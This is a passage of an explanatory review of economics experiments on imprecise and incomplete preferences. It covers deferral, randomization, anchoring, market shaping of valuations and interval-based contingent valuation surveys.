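The same participants also ranked all the gambles without being able to answer "don't know" or "exactly the same". If people are unsure about some comparisons, forcing them to answer should make their choices less consistent. Nielsen and Rigotti found violations of transitivity in 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of definite rankings when people were free not to give one. But the 1.7% rises to 3.3% if we include violations that involve "exactly the same", so most of the gap comes from indifference or from how we count it. Under forced choice, 29% of the violations involved a pair that the person had declined to rank when she had the option, compared with 22% of the consistent choices.

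People also contradicted 14% of their own definite rankings when they faced the same pair in the forced version. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reflect doubts people were not aware of, and on that reading 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. That figure is not very informative, because each person gave about 45 definite rankings, and someone who slipped at random just 5% of the time would have a 90% chance of at least one reversal. Comparing questions gives better evidence. The pairs that produced the most reversals were also the pairs that other people most often could not rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. However, reversals and "don't know" answers could both just be more frequent when a question is difficult.

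### Postponing the choice

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment by the economists Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer. Participants could commit to either a lottery or a sum of cash and receive a small bonus, or they could give up the bonus and choose between the two a week later. An indifferent person should commit and take the bonus, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted waiting as a sign of incomplete preferences. But someone who expects to feel differently about risk next week also has a reason to wait, even if she knows exactly what she prefers at any given moment.

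Costa-Gomes and colleagues used headsets instead of lotteries. Participants saw every possible menu of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from each menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each person made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four received the headset. Winners who had earlier postponed choosing from that menu paid £1 in one experiment and 50p in another.

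About a third of those who could postpone did so at least once, and these people postponed roughly 12 of the 26 choices. Of everyone who could postpone, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Someone contradicted themselves if, for example, they chose one headset over another from one menu and did the reverse from a different menu.

However, people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share who would have been consistent by choosing at random from the same menus. After the correction, the figures are 61% and 57%, so the advantage shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4.

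A personality questionnaire provides better support for indecision as the cause. It asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "I delay deciding".

| Share who never contradicted themselves | Most decisive third | Most indecisive third |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could postpone | 72% | 78% |

Being able to postpone made a large difference to indecisive people but no real difference to decisive people. These figures are not corrected for random choice, so they probably exaggerate the benefit of postponing.

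People may also have postponed to get more information. In the first experiment, they could try on the headsets before the final choice, which might have been worth £1. The second experiment removed this opportunity, and people postponed about as often. It is harder to rule out that they postponed to save effort. Only one menu came back, so anyone who postponed 12 choices never had to think through at least 11 of them. In the second experiment, postponing a choice also cost only about half a penny on average (a 1 in 104 chance of paying 50p), and an indifferent person who found the task tedious might well have paid that.

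Some people certainly postponed for reasons unrelated to comparing headsets. The first experiment included menus with just one headset. Of the 144 people who could postpone and whose answers were otherwise usable, 58 postponed on at least one of these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left those 58 people out of the main analysis.

### Picking several options

In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, Gerasimou (2021) comes closest to observing everything a person would accept. He showed 282 people 50 menus made from six pairs of gift cards and let them choose as many pairs from each menu as they liked. Some could also postpone the choice at a small cost.

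Someone who picks both A and B might be indifferent or unsure, so Gerasimou compared three models of her choices across all the menus. In the first, she has complete preferences and picks whatever is best. In the second, she has incomplete preferences and picks everything that no other option beats, as in the example with the lottery, £36 and £37. In the third, she picks only if some option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise postpones. Under the third model, picking two options means she finds them equally good, and postponing means she cannot compare them.

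The latest version, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), uses the same three models. The model with complete preferences best explained 33% of participants, and the two with incomplete preferences together best explained 22%. None of the models fit the remaining 45% well. A good fit still allows for many exceptions, and only five of the 138 people who had to pick something from every menu behaved exactly as complete preferences require.

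The payment rule gives people another reason to pick several options. One menu counted at the end. People who had picked some but not all of its options could take one of their picks and keep a cash payment of £2.40, or take an option they had not picked and lose half of the cash. So on a menu of three or four, a person with a clear favourite could add her second choice without losing any cash, in case she changed her mind. Only picking every option was risky, because the experimenter would then choose for her at random. The 15 menus with two options are therefore the most reliable, because a person with a favourite had a good reason to pick it alone.

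Gerasimou also found that about 10% of participants seemed to accept anything good enough or to like leaving the outcome to chance. A person can do either without doubting which option is better.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Many people prefer to randomize between options even when they could choose one for certain. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people lists of questions in which one option stayed the same and the other gradually improved. In each row, participants could choose either option or set the odds of getting each. Most people randomized in most of the questions, and over very large ranges. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, between 50% and 75% of participants randomized in a way that fits imprecise preferences.

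Indifference cannot explain randomizing across many rows, because the improving option can be exactly as good as the fixed one in only one row. But people may want to randomize for its own sake. Someone may see a mixture as a form of diversification, like an investor who splits her money between two funds. Economists say that such a person has convex preferences, meaning that she can rank every pair of options but prefers the mixture to either one alone.

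Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked people to bet €15 on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn contained red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other contained a known number of red balls, which decreased from 100 to 0 in steps of five over 21 questions. In each question, participants could choose an urn or say that they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them. About half of the participants said they were indifferent in more than one question.

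Cettolin and Riedl considered whether people might have ignored a change of five balls because they were insensitive to the odds or because of thick indifference, which resembles Luce's thresholds. They measured each person's sensitivity to odds with separate lotteries, and it was not low enough to explain the result. When they replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone used the random device more than once. Thresholds, carelessness and the wish to save effort should have affected both versions. The published article, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), reaches the same conclusion about mistakes and thresholds.

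The experiments had conflicting results on whether people are unsure of their preferences when they know the odds. Agranov and Ortoleva's participants randomized over wide ranges even when they knew all the odds, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants said "don't know" just as often when they knew the probability of a verb as when they didn't. Cettolin and Riedl's participants had doubts only about the unknown urn. They had to call themselves "indifferent" to use the random device. This wording may have put off people who were unsure, but it did not put them off when one urn was unknown.

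Charging people to randomize can help identify those who want to do it for its own sake. In a follow-up that Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, about a third of the people who had randomized repeatedly were always willing to pay a small amount to do so, while half never were. The first group seems to like randomizing. The second group is more likely to have been unsure, although people may also refuse to pay for something they like only a little.

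### Catching a hedge

Halevy and colleagues found a way to detect some randomizing that a preference for mixtures cannot explain. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and offered a prize of 30 Canadian dollars for betting on the larger one. In each of 12 rounds, a student could bet on the left shape, bet on the right shape or set the odds of getting each bet. For each bet, she also stated the known chance of winning the prize that she considered equally good, and could answer with a range. If a randomly drawn chance fell inside her range, a coin toss decided whether she received the bet or the drawn chance.

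Suppose she answers 45% to 55% for both bets. By including 55% in her range for the left bet, she has chosen a coin toss between that bet and a 55% chance over the 55% chance alone. She has done the same for the right bet. If she likes to hedge, then tossing another coin to decide between these two coin tosses should also be at least as good as the 55% chance.

That double toss gives her the left bet a quarter of the time, the right bet a quarter of the time and the 55% chance half of the time. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so her overall chance of winning is ½ × 50% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%. She would be giving up a 55% chance of the prize for a 52.5% chance, which makes no sense for anyone who wants the prize. So if she has complete preferences and likes to hedge, two ranges with the same upper end cannot extend above 50%. Ranges with different upper ends can both extend above 50%, but only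 if the ends are far enough apart. For example, if one range ends at 60%, the other must reach at least 80%.

Students randomized between the two bets in 63% of rounds. In 32% of those rounds they valued both bets at exactly 50%, which indicates indifference. In another 38% their answers were compatible with hedging, and in the remaining 30% their answers fit neither explanation. Halevy and colleagues treat the 30% as a minimum for incomplete preferences, because an unsure person's answers can look like hedging by chance. But some of the 30% could be errors, which would make the true figure lower. Among students who got three easy rounds right, the share was 26%, so confusion explains some of these answers but probably not most.

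One pair of squares and one pair of rectangles had almost the same areas, and students bet correctly about equally often on both, 58% and 55% of the time. For the squares they only had to compare one side, but for the rectangles they had to weigh height against width.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Valued both bets at exactly 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Gave a range for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |

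An experimenter who recorded only the bets would have found the two pairs equally difficult. But students mostly treated the bets as equal with the squares, and mostly did not know how to value them with the rectangles.

Everyone in this experiment wanted the prize, so the students were unsure about a fact, not about what they valued. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) tested explanations for why people mix lotteries and found that fewer than 15% of observations were consistent with convex preferences. Hedging may therefore explain even less of the randomizing between lotteries than of the randomizing between bets on shapes. But some people with clear preferences may mix lotteries because they make random errors, so ruling out hedging does not by itself show that people were unsure.

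## Do experience and market feedback narrow the range?

Experience makes people's answers more consistent, but there is little evidence that it makes people more certain of them. In repeated auctions, the gap between buying and selling values shrinks, while preference reversals remain about as common as before. After eight rounds of trading, irrelevant prices still affect what people say a lottery is worth. The auction experiments recorded people's values but didn't ask how sure people were of them, so they give only indirect evidence about the width of the imprecision interval.

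### Three predictions

Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals in 1979, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. On this view, people have consistent preferences but don't always know at first what they are. They make mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, which practice and incentives gradually correct.

In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden contrasted this with the shaping hypothesis, that people adjust their values towards the market prices they see. On this hypothesis, someone who has watched a lottery sell for £7 will ask for a price closer to £7 when selling it herself, even though the market price reflects only how other people feel about the risk.

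In the same year, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec proposed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that a person's first valuation is largely arbitrary, but that she keeps her later valuations consistent with it. Her answers then look as orderly as they would if her preferences were settled.

These hypotheses differ on what will happen to two groups of people who value the same thing after seeing different irrelevant numbers.

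| Hypothesis | The two groups' values | Each person's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered preference | Converge | Shrinks around her true value |
| Shaping | Each move towards the prices that group sees | No clear prediction |
| Coherent arbitrariness | Stay apart | Shrinks around an arbitrary value |

A narrower interval would therefore not by itself show that people had discovered a true value, because they might just have settled on an arbitrary one.

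### Social security numbers and annoying sounds

Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay for each. Either answer could decide whether they actually bought a product.

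Students with above-median digits stated values 57% to 107% higher than the others did. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the lowest digits would pay $16 on average, and the 20% with the highest would pay $56. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they valued more, but not how much either was worth to them.

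Ariely and colleagues explain this with something very like an imprecision interval. They imagine a buyer who would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Her digits are 25, which falls inside both ranges, so the ranges don't determine whether she should buy either wine at $25. If she happens to say she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she treats this as a precedent. The ordinary wine must now be worth at least $25 to her, and the rare one must be worth more.

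To test whether experience would remove the effect, the researchers used a sound, which people could sample fully before valuing it. They played 132 people at MIT a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and did not ask the rest. Everyone then stated, nine times, the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds.

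People who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and people who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer sounds, but the gap between them did not narrow over the nine trials. After each answer, the computer checked that participants would refuse 5 cents less and accept 5 cents more, and asked them to reconsider if not. Everyone therefore had to answer as if they knew their value to within 5 cents, even though one earlier question had shifted the average by 20 cents.

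A third experiment, with 90 students and sounds ten times as long, showed how an arbitrary first answer can constrain later ones. Some students valued 100 seconds of noise first and worked up to 600, while others started with 600 and worked down.

| Length of sound | Average price if valued first | Average price if valued last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

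The first answers hardly reflected the length of the sound, since people asked only 37% more for a sound six times as long. But once they had named a price, they had to ask more for longer sounds or less for shorter ones, and the two groups' prices ended up far apart.

The first number people saw also mattered more than the latest one. In another experiment, 44 students heard three sounds and considered 10, 50 and 90 cents, either in that order or in reverse. By the third sound they had all seen the same three amounts, but those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 asked for 63. If they had treated the amounts as information about the sounds, the order should not have mattered.

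Other comparisons seemed unaffected. In the experiment with longer sounds, the students ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream, and their social security numbers made no detectable difference to the ranking. The effect also occurred when no money was involved. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people to choose between listening to the scream and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. To avoid the drink, those who had first considered one minute of noise would listen for 82 seconds on average, and those who had first considered three minutes would listen for 162.

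### How much does a random number matter?

Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the experiment with consumer products at a Los Angeles laboratory, using a computer-generated random number instead of social security digits. They also tried it with lotteries.

| Experiment | Participants | Correlations between the number and people's values |
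|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues: buying six products | 55 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues: selling six products | 79 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Buying six products | 78 | −0.08 to −0.01 |
| Selling six products, with less explanation of the payment rule | 79 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| Selling six lotteries | 108 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

Only two of the 24 correlations in the new experiments were statistically significant, and we would expect about one by chance. The samples were large enough to detect effects of the original size. If the true correlation for a product had been 0.32, the lowest in the original study, a sample of 79 would have produced a significant result about nine times in ten.

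Fudenberg and colleagues still think the effect is real but small. In their first experiment, people with numbers of 80 or more valued all six products more highly, on average, than people with numbers below 20. But the same people valued every product, so a few who habitually asked for more could have produced all six differences.

The switch from social security numbers to computer-generated ones may also have mattered. In an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, a third of participants thought a number based on their social security digits was informative. The products and the setting were different too. However, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with annoying sounds and, according to Fudenberg and colleagues, found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

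Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies from 24 articles. They found a moderate overall correlation between the numbers people saw and the values they stated, smaller than in the early studies. The correlation was stronger outside the laboratory and when the number was not random, and weaker when people were selling.

A non-random number may be informative. If a researcher mentions what somebody else paid for a bottle of wine, a person who knows little about wine could reasonably revise her own valuation of it. Some of the overall effect may therefore come from learning about the product, which is compatible with stable preferences.

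Financial incentives made no discernible difference, which gives little support to the discovered preference hypothesis. This was a weak test, though, because most of the studies offered no incentives, and many of the others paid only one randomly chosen participant.

### What an auction can correct

People can discover their preferences in markets only if they can learn when they have made a mistake. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) argue that the most credible mechanism for this is market discipline, in which people correct errors that have cost them something.

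Suppose a lottery is worth £4 to someone, but she asks for £5. If the market price is £4.50, she keeps the lottery and misses a profit, so she has a reason to ask for less next time. If the price is £6, she sells for £6, as she would have if she had asked for £4. If the price is £3, she rightly keeps the lottery, as she also would have if she had asked for £4. She can discover her mistake only when the price is between £4 and £5, so an auction can reach the right price while many of the people in it continue to state the wrong values.

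Shaping, in which people's bids and asking prices drift towards the prices they see, can easily look like people discovering their own preferences. In many experiments, the second-highest bid sets the price for buyers, and the second-lowest asking price sets it for sellers. If people drift towards these prices, bids will rise and asking prices will fall, so the gap between them will shrink even if nobody has learned more about what they prefer.

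Knetsch, Tang and Thaler found this with coffee mugs in groups of ten. But when they used the ninth-ranked bid or asking price as the market price instead, bids fell with repetition and asking prices rose. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, changing the rule should not have reversed the direction in which their bids and asking prices moved.

To avoid this bias, the 2007 experiment used the median bid or asking price. Its 175 participants traded in groups of five or seven. The $-bet was a 19% chance of £18, and the P-bet was an 81% chance of £4. Participants took part in six rounds of buying and six of selling for each bet, then chose between the two bets.

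| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling value minus buying value, $-bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Selling value minus buying value, P-bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Reversals based on selling values | 49 standard, 10 opposite | 42 standard, 19 opposite |
| Reversals based on buying values | 39 standard, 10 opposite | 41 standard, 12 opposite |

By the sixth round, the difference between market prices in the buying and selling auctions was no longer statistically significant for either bet, which fits the idea of market discipline. But total reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 for selling values and from 49 to 53 for buying values.

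Loomes and colleagues suggest that the two anomalies have different causes. People may start out by bargaining, asking for more than a bet is worth to them when selling and offering less when buying, and then learn from an auction that this doesn't benefit them. But they can't learn from an auction that they have overvalued a long shot relative to a safer bet.

People chose between the bets only once, so practice might have changed their choices instead of their values. The researchers think more people would then have picked the P-bet, making reversals more common, because people in other experiments tended to choose more cautiously as they went on.

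An earlier experiment by Cox and Grether looks more favourable to discovery. Over repeated selling auctions, reversals became less lopsided and, to some extent, less frequent. But the second-lowest asking price set the market price, and people's asking prices followed earlier market prices. Low market prices would pull down values for the $-bet most, because those values can go higher, so shaping could have produced the improvement.

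### Prices that carry no information

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, found a way to separate shaping from market discipline. In groups of five or seven, their 204 participants stated how much they would accept to sell lotteries, and the median answer set the price. Each auction lasted eight rounds. The lotteries paid out only at the end of the session, so between rounds participants learned only the market price and whether they had sold.

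In one auction, each participant had a lottery ticket that paid £50 with a 5% chance and £1 otherwise. Before trading, they predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of ranges. One list started at "£20 or more" and worked down, while the other started at £1 to £2 and worked up in small steps. The first list produced an average prediction of £12.11, and the second produced an average of £6.72.

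The predictions carried over into trading. Market prices in the first round averaged £10.19 in the groups with the high list and £6.90 in those with the low list. By the eighth round they had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38, so more than half the original difference remained.

The second part of the experiment removed market discipline almost entirely. Some participants had a lottery that paid £9 with a 20% chance and £2 otherwise, an average of £3.40. The researchers grouped them with people who owned better lotteries, so that the market price always fell between £7 and £9. Nearly all of them sold at this price whatever they had asked for, so they had no costly mistakes to correct. Their average valuation still rose from £4.64 to £5.67 over eight rounds. In control groups, where everyone had the same lottery, the average valuation fell from £4.25 to £3.83.

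The same prices also lowered valuations of a lottery with an average payoff of £12.60, though by less. Valuations fell from £10.91 to £10.09, compared with £11.17 to £10.97 in the control groups.

Isoni and colleagues then restored market discipline by grouping owners of the same lottery together. People with the £3.40 lottery lowered their valuations as soon as they joined a new group, before seeing a new price. Over the next eight rounds, the market price fell from £5.53 to £4.42, still above the £3.68 that the control groups had reached.

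Prices should have converged if people had been discovering exact values, and people with no underlying preferences would have had no reason to lower their valuations when they joined a new group. Isoni and colleagues suggest that an imprecision interval would explain both results. Suppose someone is sure that her lottery is worth between £3 and £5. If she keeps it when the price is £6, she knows that she should have sold. If she keeps it when the price is £4.50, she cannot tell whether she made a mistake. Market discipline can therefore bring her valuation back inside the interval, but it cannot move her valuation any closer to an exact value.

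On this account, we should not expect an auction to narrow a person's interval, because she would not recognize a loss at any price inside it. Eight rounds may also have been too few for prices to converge. The researchers fitted a curve to the trend and estimated that prices in the first auction would have settled at £6.35 and £4.75, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

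### Consistent answers and narrow intervals

A person can give the same answer every time and still be unsure, so researchers who record only one value each time cannot tell whether her range of uncertainty has changed.

People's valuations tend to become more alike when they trade in the same market, which is easy to mistake for people discovering their own preferences. Ariely and colleagues ran an auction in which 53 students bid for payment to listen to the scream, after first considering either 10 cents or $1. The spread of bids narrowed in seven of the eight groups. But for 60 seconds of the sound, students who had considered 10 cents asked for 67 cents on average, while those who had considered $1 asked for $2.11. The two sets of groups showed no sign of converging over nine rounds. In Isoni and colleagues' auctions, too, valuations usually became more similar within groups and more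 different between them.

Training can also make a person's choices and prices agree. Chu and Chu took people through trades that cost them money whenever they reversed their preferences. They soon stopped reversing, even on new pairs of bets. Cherry and Shogren found similar effects when they only explained such trades with hypothetical examples. A short explanation can teach people that their choices and prices should agree, but it is unlikely to teach them what either bet is worth to them.

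Loomes and colleagues found in their 2007 experiment that the difference between a participant's selling and buying values varied from person to person almost as much in the sixth round as in the first. They infer that people's valuations remained imprecise, and that experience only brought the range of selling values into line with the range of buying values. That may be right, but some of the variation could have come from lasting differences between people, such as a habit of bargaining hard. We also cannot tell from the variation whether anyone felt more or less sure of their valuations.

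The best direct evidence is still Cubitt and colleagues' finding that the average interval barely changed when people valued the same lotteries again. This counts against the idea that repetition alone narrows the interval, but the study had only one repetition and gave no feedback about prices, so it does not rule out an effect of market experience.

One result from the experiment with three sounds could be a sign of narrowing. After the first sound, 55% of the people offered 10 cents said they would listen again, compared with 73% of those offered 90 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the third sound, the figures were 41% and 82%. Perhaps both amounts were inside many people's intervals at first and outside them later.

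But by then the two groups had also come to value the sounds differently. The people offered 90 cents for the third sound had started with 10 cents, so the new offer may have seemed generous to them. Those who had started with 90 cents were now offered 10, which may have seemed stingy. This could have produced a larger difference even if nobody had become surer. And if people did become surer, it was of values that the first question had influenced.

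### Do irrelevant numbers move values only within the interval?

If preferences are stable but imprecise, an irrelevant number should affect only answers that a person was unsure about. None of these experiments tested this directly, because none measured people's intervals before showing them a number. We can only check whether the effects are small enough to fit inside plausible intervals.

The original keyboard result is hard to explain with preference imprecision. If the social security numbers caused the whole difference between $16 and $56, a typical interval would have to be about $40 wide, and people would be sure of little more than that a keyboard was worth a few dollars and less than its full price. The later results require much narrower intervals. In Fudenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the average selling value of a keyboard was only $8 higher for people with the highest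 numbers than for people with the lowest. In their buying experiment, the average value was $2 lower for people with the highest numbers.

Cubitt and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of how wide the intervals might be for the lotteries in Isoni and colleagues' experiment. Their intervals were about 15% to 25% as wide as the gap between a lottery's best and worst prizes. For the lottery that paid £2 or £9, that would be £1.05 to £1.75. After the auctions with market discipline, the price was £0.74 above the control price, a difference that would fit inside such an interval. Before the auctions, when people had no costly mistakes to correct, the average valuation was £1.84 above the control average, slightly more than the widest such interval. For the lottery that paid £1 or £50, the interval would be more than £7 wide, and the remaining difference in prices was only £1.95.

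This pattern fits a loose version of the imprecision account, in which irrelevant prices can push a person's valuation outside their interval until a costly mistake leads them to move it back. It fits less well with a strict version, in which people never answer from outside their interval. But these results are averages from different groups of people, which can hide large individual effects. If only half of the participants responded to the prices, those who did must have shifted their valuations by about twice the average.

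Uncertainty alone also does not seem to make people follow any number they see. Fudenberg and colleagues' lotteries included a 10% chance of $100, the kind of bet that people find especially hard to value in money. A random number still had no detectable effect on how much people valued it, whereas predicted and actual market prices clearly affected how people valued the lotteries in Isoni and colleagues' experiment. People may be influenced mainly by numbers that seem relevant to the question. However, Chapman and Johnson found a correlation of 0.45 between people's social security digits and the value they gave a lottery, although that lottery was imaginary and had more awkward odds and prizes.

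A direct test would ask people to mark the range of amounts they are unsure about, show them a number inside or outside that range, and then ask for a value. If people have stable but imprecise preferences, their values should stay within the range, and the number should shift values more for people with wider ranges. But people might stay inside a range they have just marked only to be consistent, so other participants would need to see the number first and mark their ranges afterwards. If a higher number raised both ends of these ranges, it would have changed comparisons that people were sure about, and those comparisons could not belong to a stable core.

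## How can surveys value public goods when people answer with a range?

Researchers can turn people's ranges into an average value for a public good, but the average depends heavily on how uncertain answers are counted. *Multiple bounded discrete choice contingent valuation* (Vossler, 2003) estimated what students at Cornell University would pay each year for steadier water releases from a dam. The average was $19 if only "definitely yes" counted as a yes, $46 if "probably yes" also counted, and $120 if "not sure" did too. Researchers can avoid choosing between such figures by reporting lower and upper bounds, which are sometimes enough to decide whether a project is worth its cost.

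These surveys use contingent valuation to value goods that have no market price. Researchers describe a change, such as cleaner bathing water, and ask people what they would pay for it. For example, Håkansson (2007), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Valuation Uncertainty*, valued an increase in the number of wild salmon in the Vindel River in northern Sweden. Most Swedes seldom visit the river, so their travel spending is a poor measure of what the fish are worth to them. Much of the value comes from knowing that the salmon exist or that other people will enjoy them.

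We should expect wide imprecision intervals for goods like this. Hardly anyone has paid for a thousand more salmon in a distant river, so people lack the experience that gives wine buyers some idea of what they would pay for another bottle. There is also no market to correct their mistakes. Researchers cannot use a payment rule such as Buyer-Seller Uncertainty either, because nobody can buy or sell a private share of a salmon run.

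In *Imprecise Preferences and Survey Design in Contingent Valuation*, Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1997) reported on a survey about road safety. People's stated values were considerably imprecise, showed several systematic biases, and did not vary with the size or quality of the safety improvement. They concluded that standard assumptions about preferences may be much too strong for goods of this kind. They also criticized the best-known guidelines for contingent valuation for possibly relying far too heavily on people having precise preferences.

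Those guidelines came from a panel of economists that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration convened in 1993, after critics had attacked the method. The panel, led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, recommended asking each person whether she would accept a project at one given price, partly because people are more used to such choices than to naming a price. A person with imprecise preferences can answer confidently if the price is outside her interval. If the price is inside it, she still has to say yes or no, and the researcher can't tell that she was unsure.

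### Five ways to ask

Suppose researchers ask a woman what she would pay for cleaner water at her local beach. She is sure she would pay an extra £10 a year and sure she would not pay £20, but is unsure about the amounts in between. Her answers depend on the format of the question.

| Format | Sample question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no with "not sure" | Would you vote for the clean-up if it added £15 a year to your water bill? | Not sure |
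| Yes/no with a certainty rating | Would you vote for it at £15 a year? If yes, how certain are you, from 1 to 10, that you would pay? | Yes, 6 |
| Grid of prices | How would you vote at £5, £10, £15, £20 and £30? | "Definitely yes" at £5 and £10, "not sure" at £15, "definitely no" at £20 and £30 |
| Two-way payment ladder | Would you definitely pay £1? £2? £3? (and so on) Is £125 definitely too much? £104? £93? (and so on) | Would pay up to £10, would not pay £20 or more, no answer for £13 and £15 |
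| Freely stated interval | What would you pay, either as an exact amount or between two amounts? | Between £10 and £20 |

The yes/no question without a "not sure" option is still the most common format. Economists think it gives people good reason to answer honestly when everyone would have to pay for an approved project and the survey might affect the decision. But as Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) point out, a single yes or no contains little information, which can make estimates imprecise and unreliable. Adding a "not sure" option reveals doubt only at the one price the person is shown. If the researchers had asked this woman about £5, they would not have learned that she was unsure about anything.

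A certainty rating also applies to only one price and is hard to convert into money. In Håkansson's example, someone is 60% certain that she would pay 100 kronor. This could mean that the project is worth 60 kronor to her on average, or that there is a 40% chance she would pay nothing. Researchers who use such ratings also have to assume that people judge their own certainty accurately and all use the scale in the same way.

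Welsh and Poe (1998), in *Elicitation Effects in Contingent Valuation*, introduced a grid that lists a wide range of prices. For each price, a person usually chooses one of five answers: "definitely yes", "probably yes", "not sure", "probably no" or "definitely no". She sees all the prices at once, so a later price cannot surprise her, as it might if an interviewer asked about £15, heard a yes and then asked for £30.

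Hanley and Kriström used the payment ladder in the winter of 1999/2000 to value cleaner bathing water in the Scottish towns of Ayr and Irvine. Interviewers started at £1 and moved up until the person no longer said she would definitely pay. They then started at £125 and moved down until she was no longer sure the amount was too much. The ladder therefore records the same two limits as the price disc described earlier. Hanley, Kriström and Shogren (2009) later called the distance between them the "value gap".

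The average limits for the 783 respondents were £6.86 and £12.66 a year. Hanley and Kriström, in *What's it worth?*, count 781 people as having given a range. That count is a poor measure of how many were in doubt, since about 36% had an upper limit of zero. The ladder can also make someone who knows her exact value appear to have a range. If that value is £80, she will accept £70 and reject £93, the next amount on the ladder, leaving a gap of £23.

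In the last format, people choose their own limits. Håkansson (2008) introduced it for the salmon survey in *A new valuation question*. She sent the question to 1,785 people, and about 55% of those willing to pay something gave an interval. Very few of them left the question blank. The researcher doesn't have to decide what "probably" means, but people tend to use round numbers, so someone who writes "100 to 200 kronor" may not have thought hard about either limit.

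### From ranges to an average

Let L be the highest amount that a person is sure she would pay, and U the lowest amount that she is sure she would not pay. Let F(t) be the share of the population whose willingness to pay is t or less. The chance that a randomly chosen person's willingness to pay is between L and U is then F(U) − F(L). Multiplying these chances for all *n* respondents gives the interval likelihood:

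[F(U₁) − F(L₁)] × [F(U₂) − F(L₂)] × … × [F(Uₙ) − F(Lₙ)]

Researchers choose the F that maximises this product and calculate the average from it. Yes/no answers fit the same formula. Someone who says yes to £15 has a lower limit of £15 and no upper limit, so she contributes 1 − F(15), while someone who says no contributes F(15).

Suppose five people give these ranges.

| Respondent | Sure she would pay | Sure she would not pay |
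|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £5 |
| 2 | £5 | £15 |
| 3 | £10 | £20 |
| 4 | £10 | £30 |
| 5 | £20 | £40 |
| **Average** | **£9** | **£22** |

The last row gives lower and upper bounds on the average. Whatever each person would actually pay within her range, the average for the five must be between £9 and £22.

The interval likelihood gives a narrower answer. It is highest when everyone's value lies in one of three bands where the ranges overlap most: £0 to £5, £10 to £15 and £20 to £30. If the shares of people in these bands are *p*, *q* and *r*, the likelihood is

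*p* × *q* × *q* × (*q* + *r*) × *r*

because respondent 1 can only be in the first band, respondents 2 and 3 in the second, respondent 4 in the second or third, and respondent 5 in the third. With a third of people in each band, the product is 0.008. It reaches its maximum of 0.012 with 20% in the first band, 53% in the second and 27% in the third. The average is then between £10.67 and £17, depending on where people's values lie within the bands. Taking the middle of each band gives £13.83.

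This extra precision depends on the assumption that a person's range is unrelated to where her value lies within it. Respondent 3 said only that her limits were £10 and £20, but the method places her value between £10 and £15 because respondent 2's value could also lie there. If all five people would pay only the bottom of their range, the true average is £9, which is below every average the likelihood allows.

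Ekström (2010), in *Nonparametric estimation for classic and interval open-ended data in contingent valuation*, studied this problem with simulated surveys of 200 people. The usual interval likelihood underestimated willingness to pay when people's values tended to be near the top of their ranges, and overestimated it when they tended to be near the bottom.

He proposed a correction that uses people who give both an exact amount and an interval, as many anglers had accidentally done in a survey about Baltic salmon. If their exact amounts are usually a fifth of the way up their intervals, the researcher can assume the same is true of people who gave only an interval. In the simulations, this removed most of the bias. But people who volunteer an exact amount may be surer than the rest and may pick it differently.

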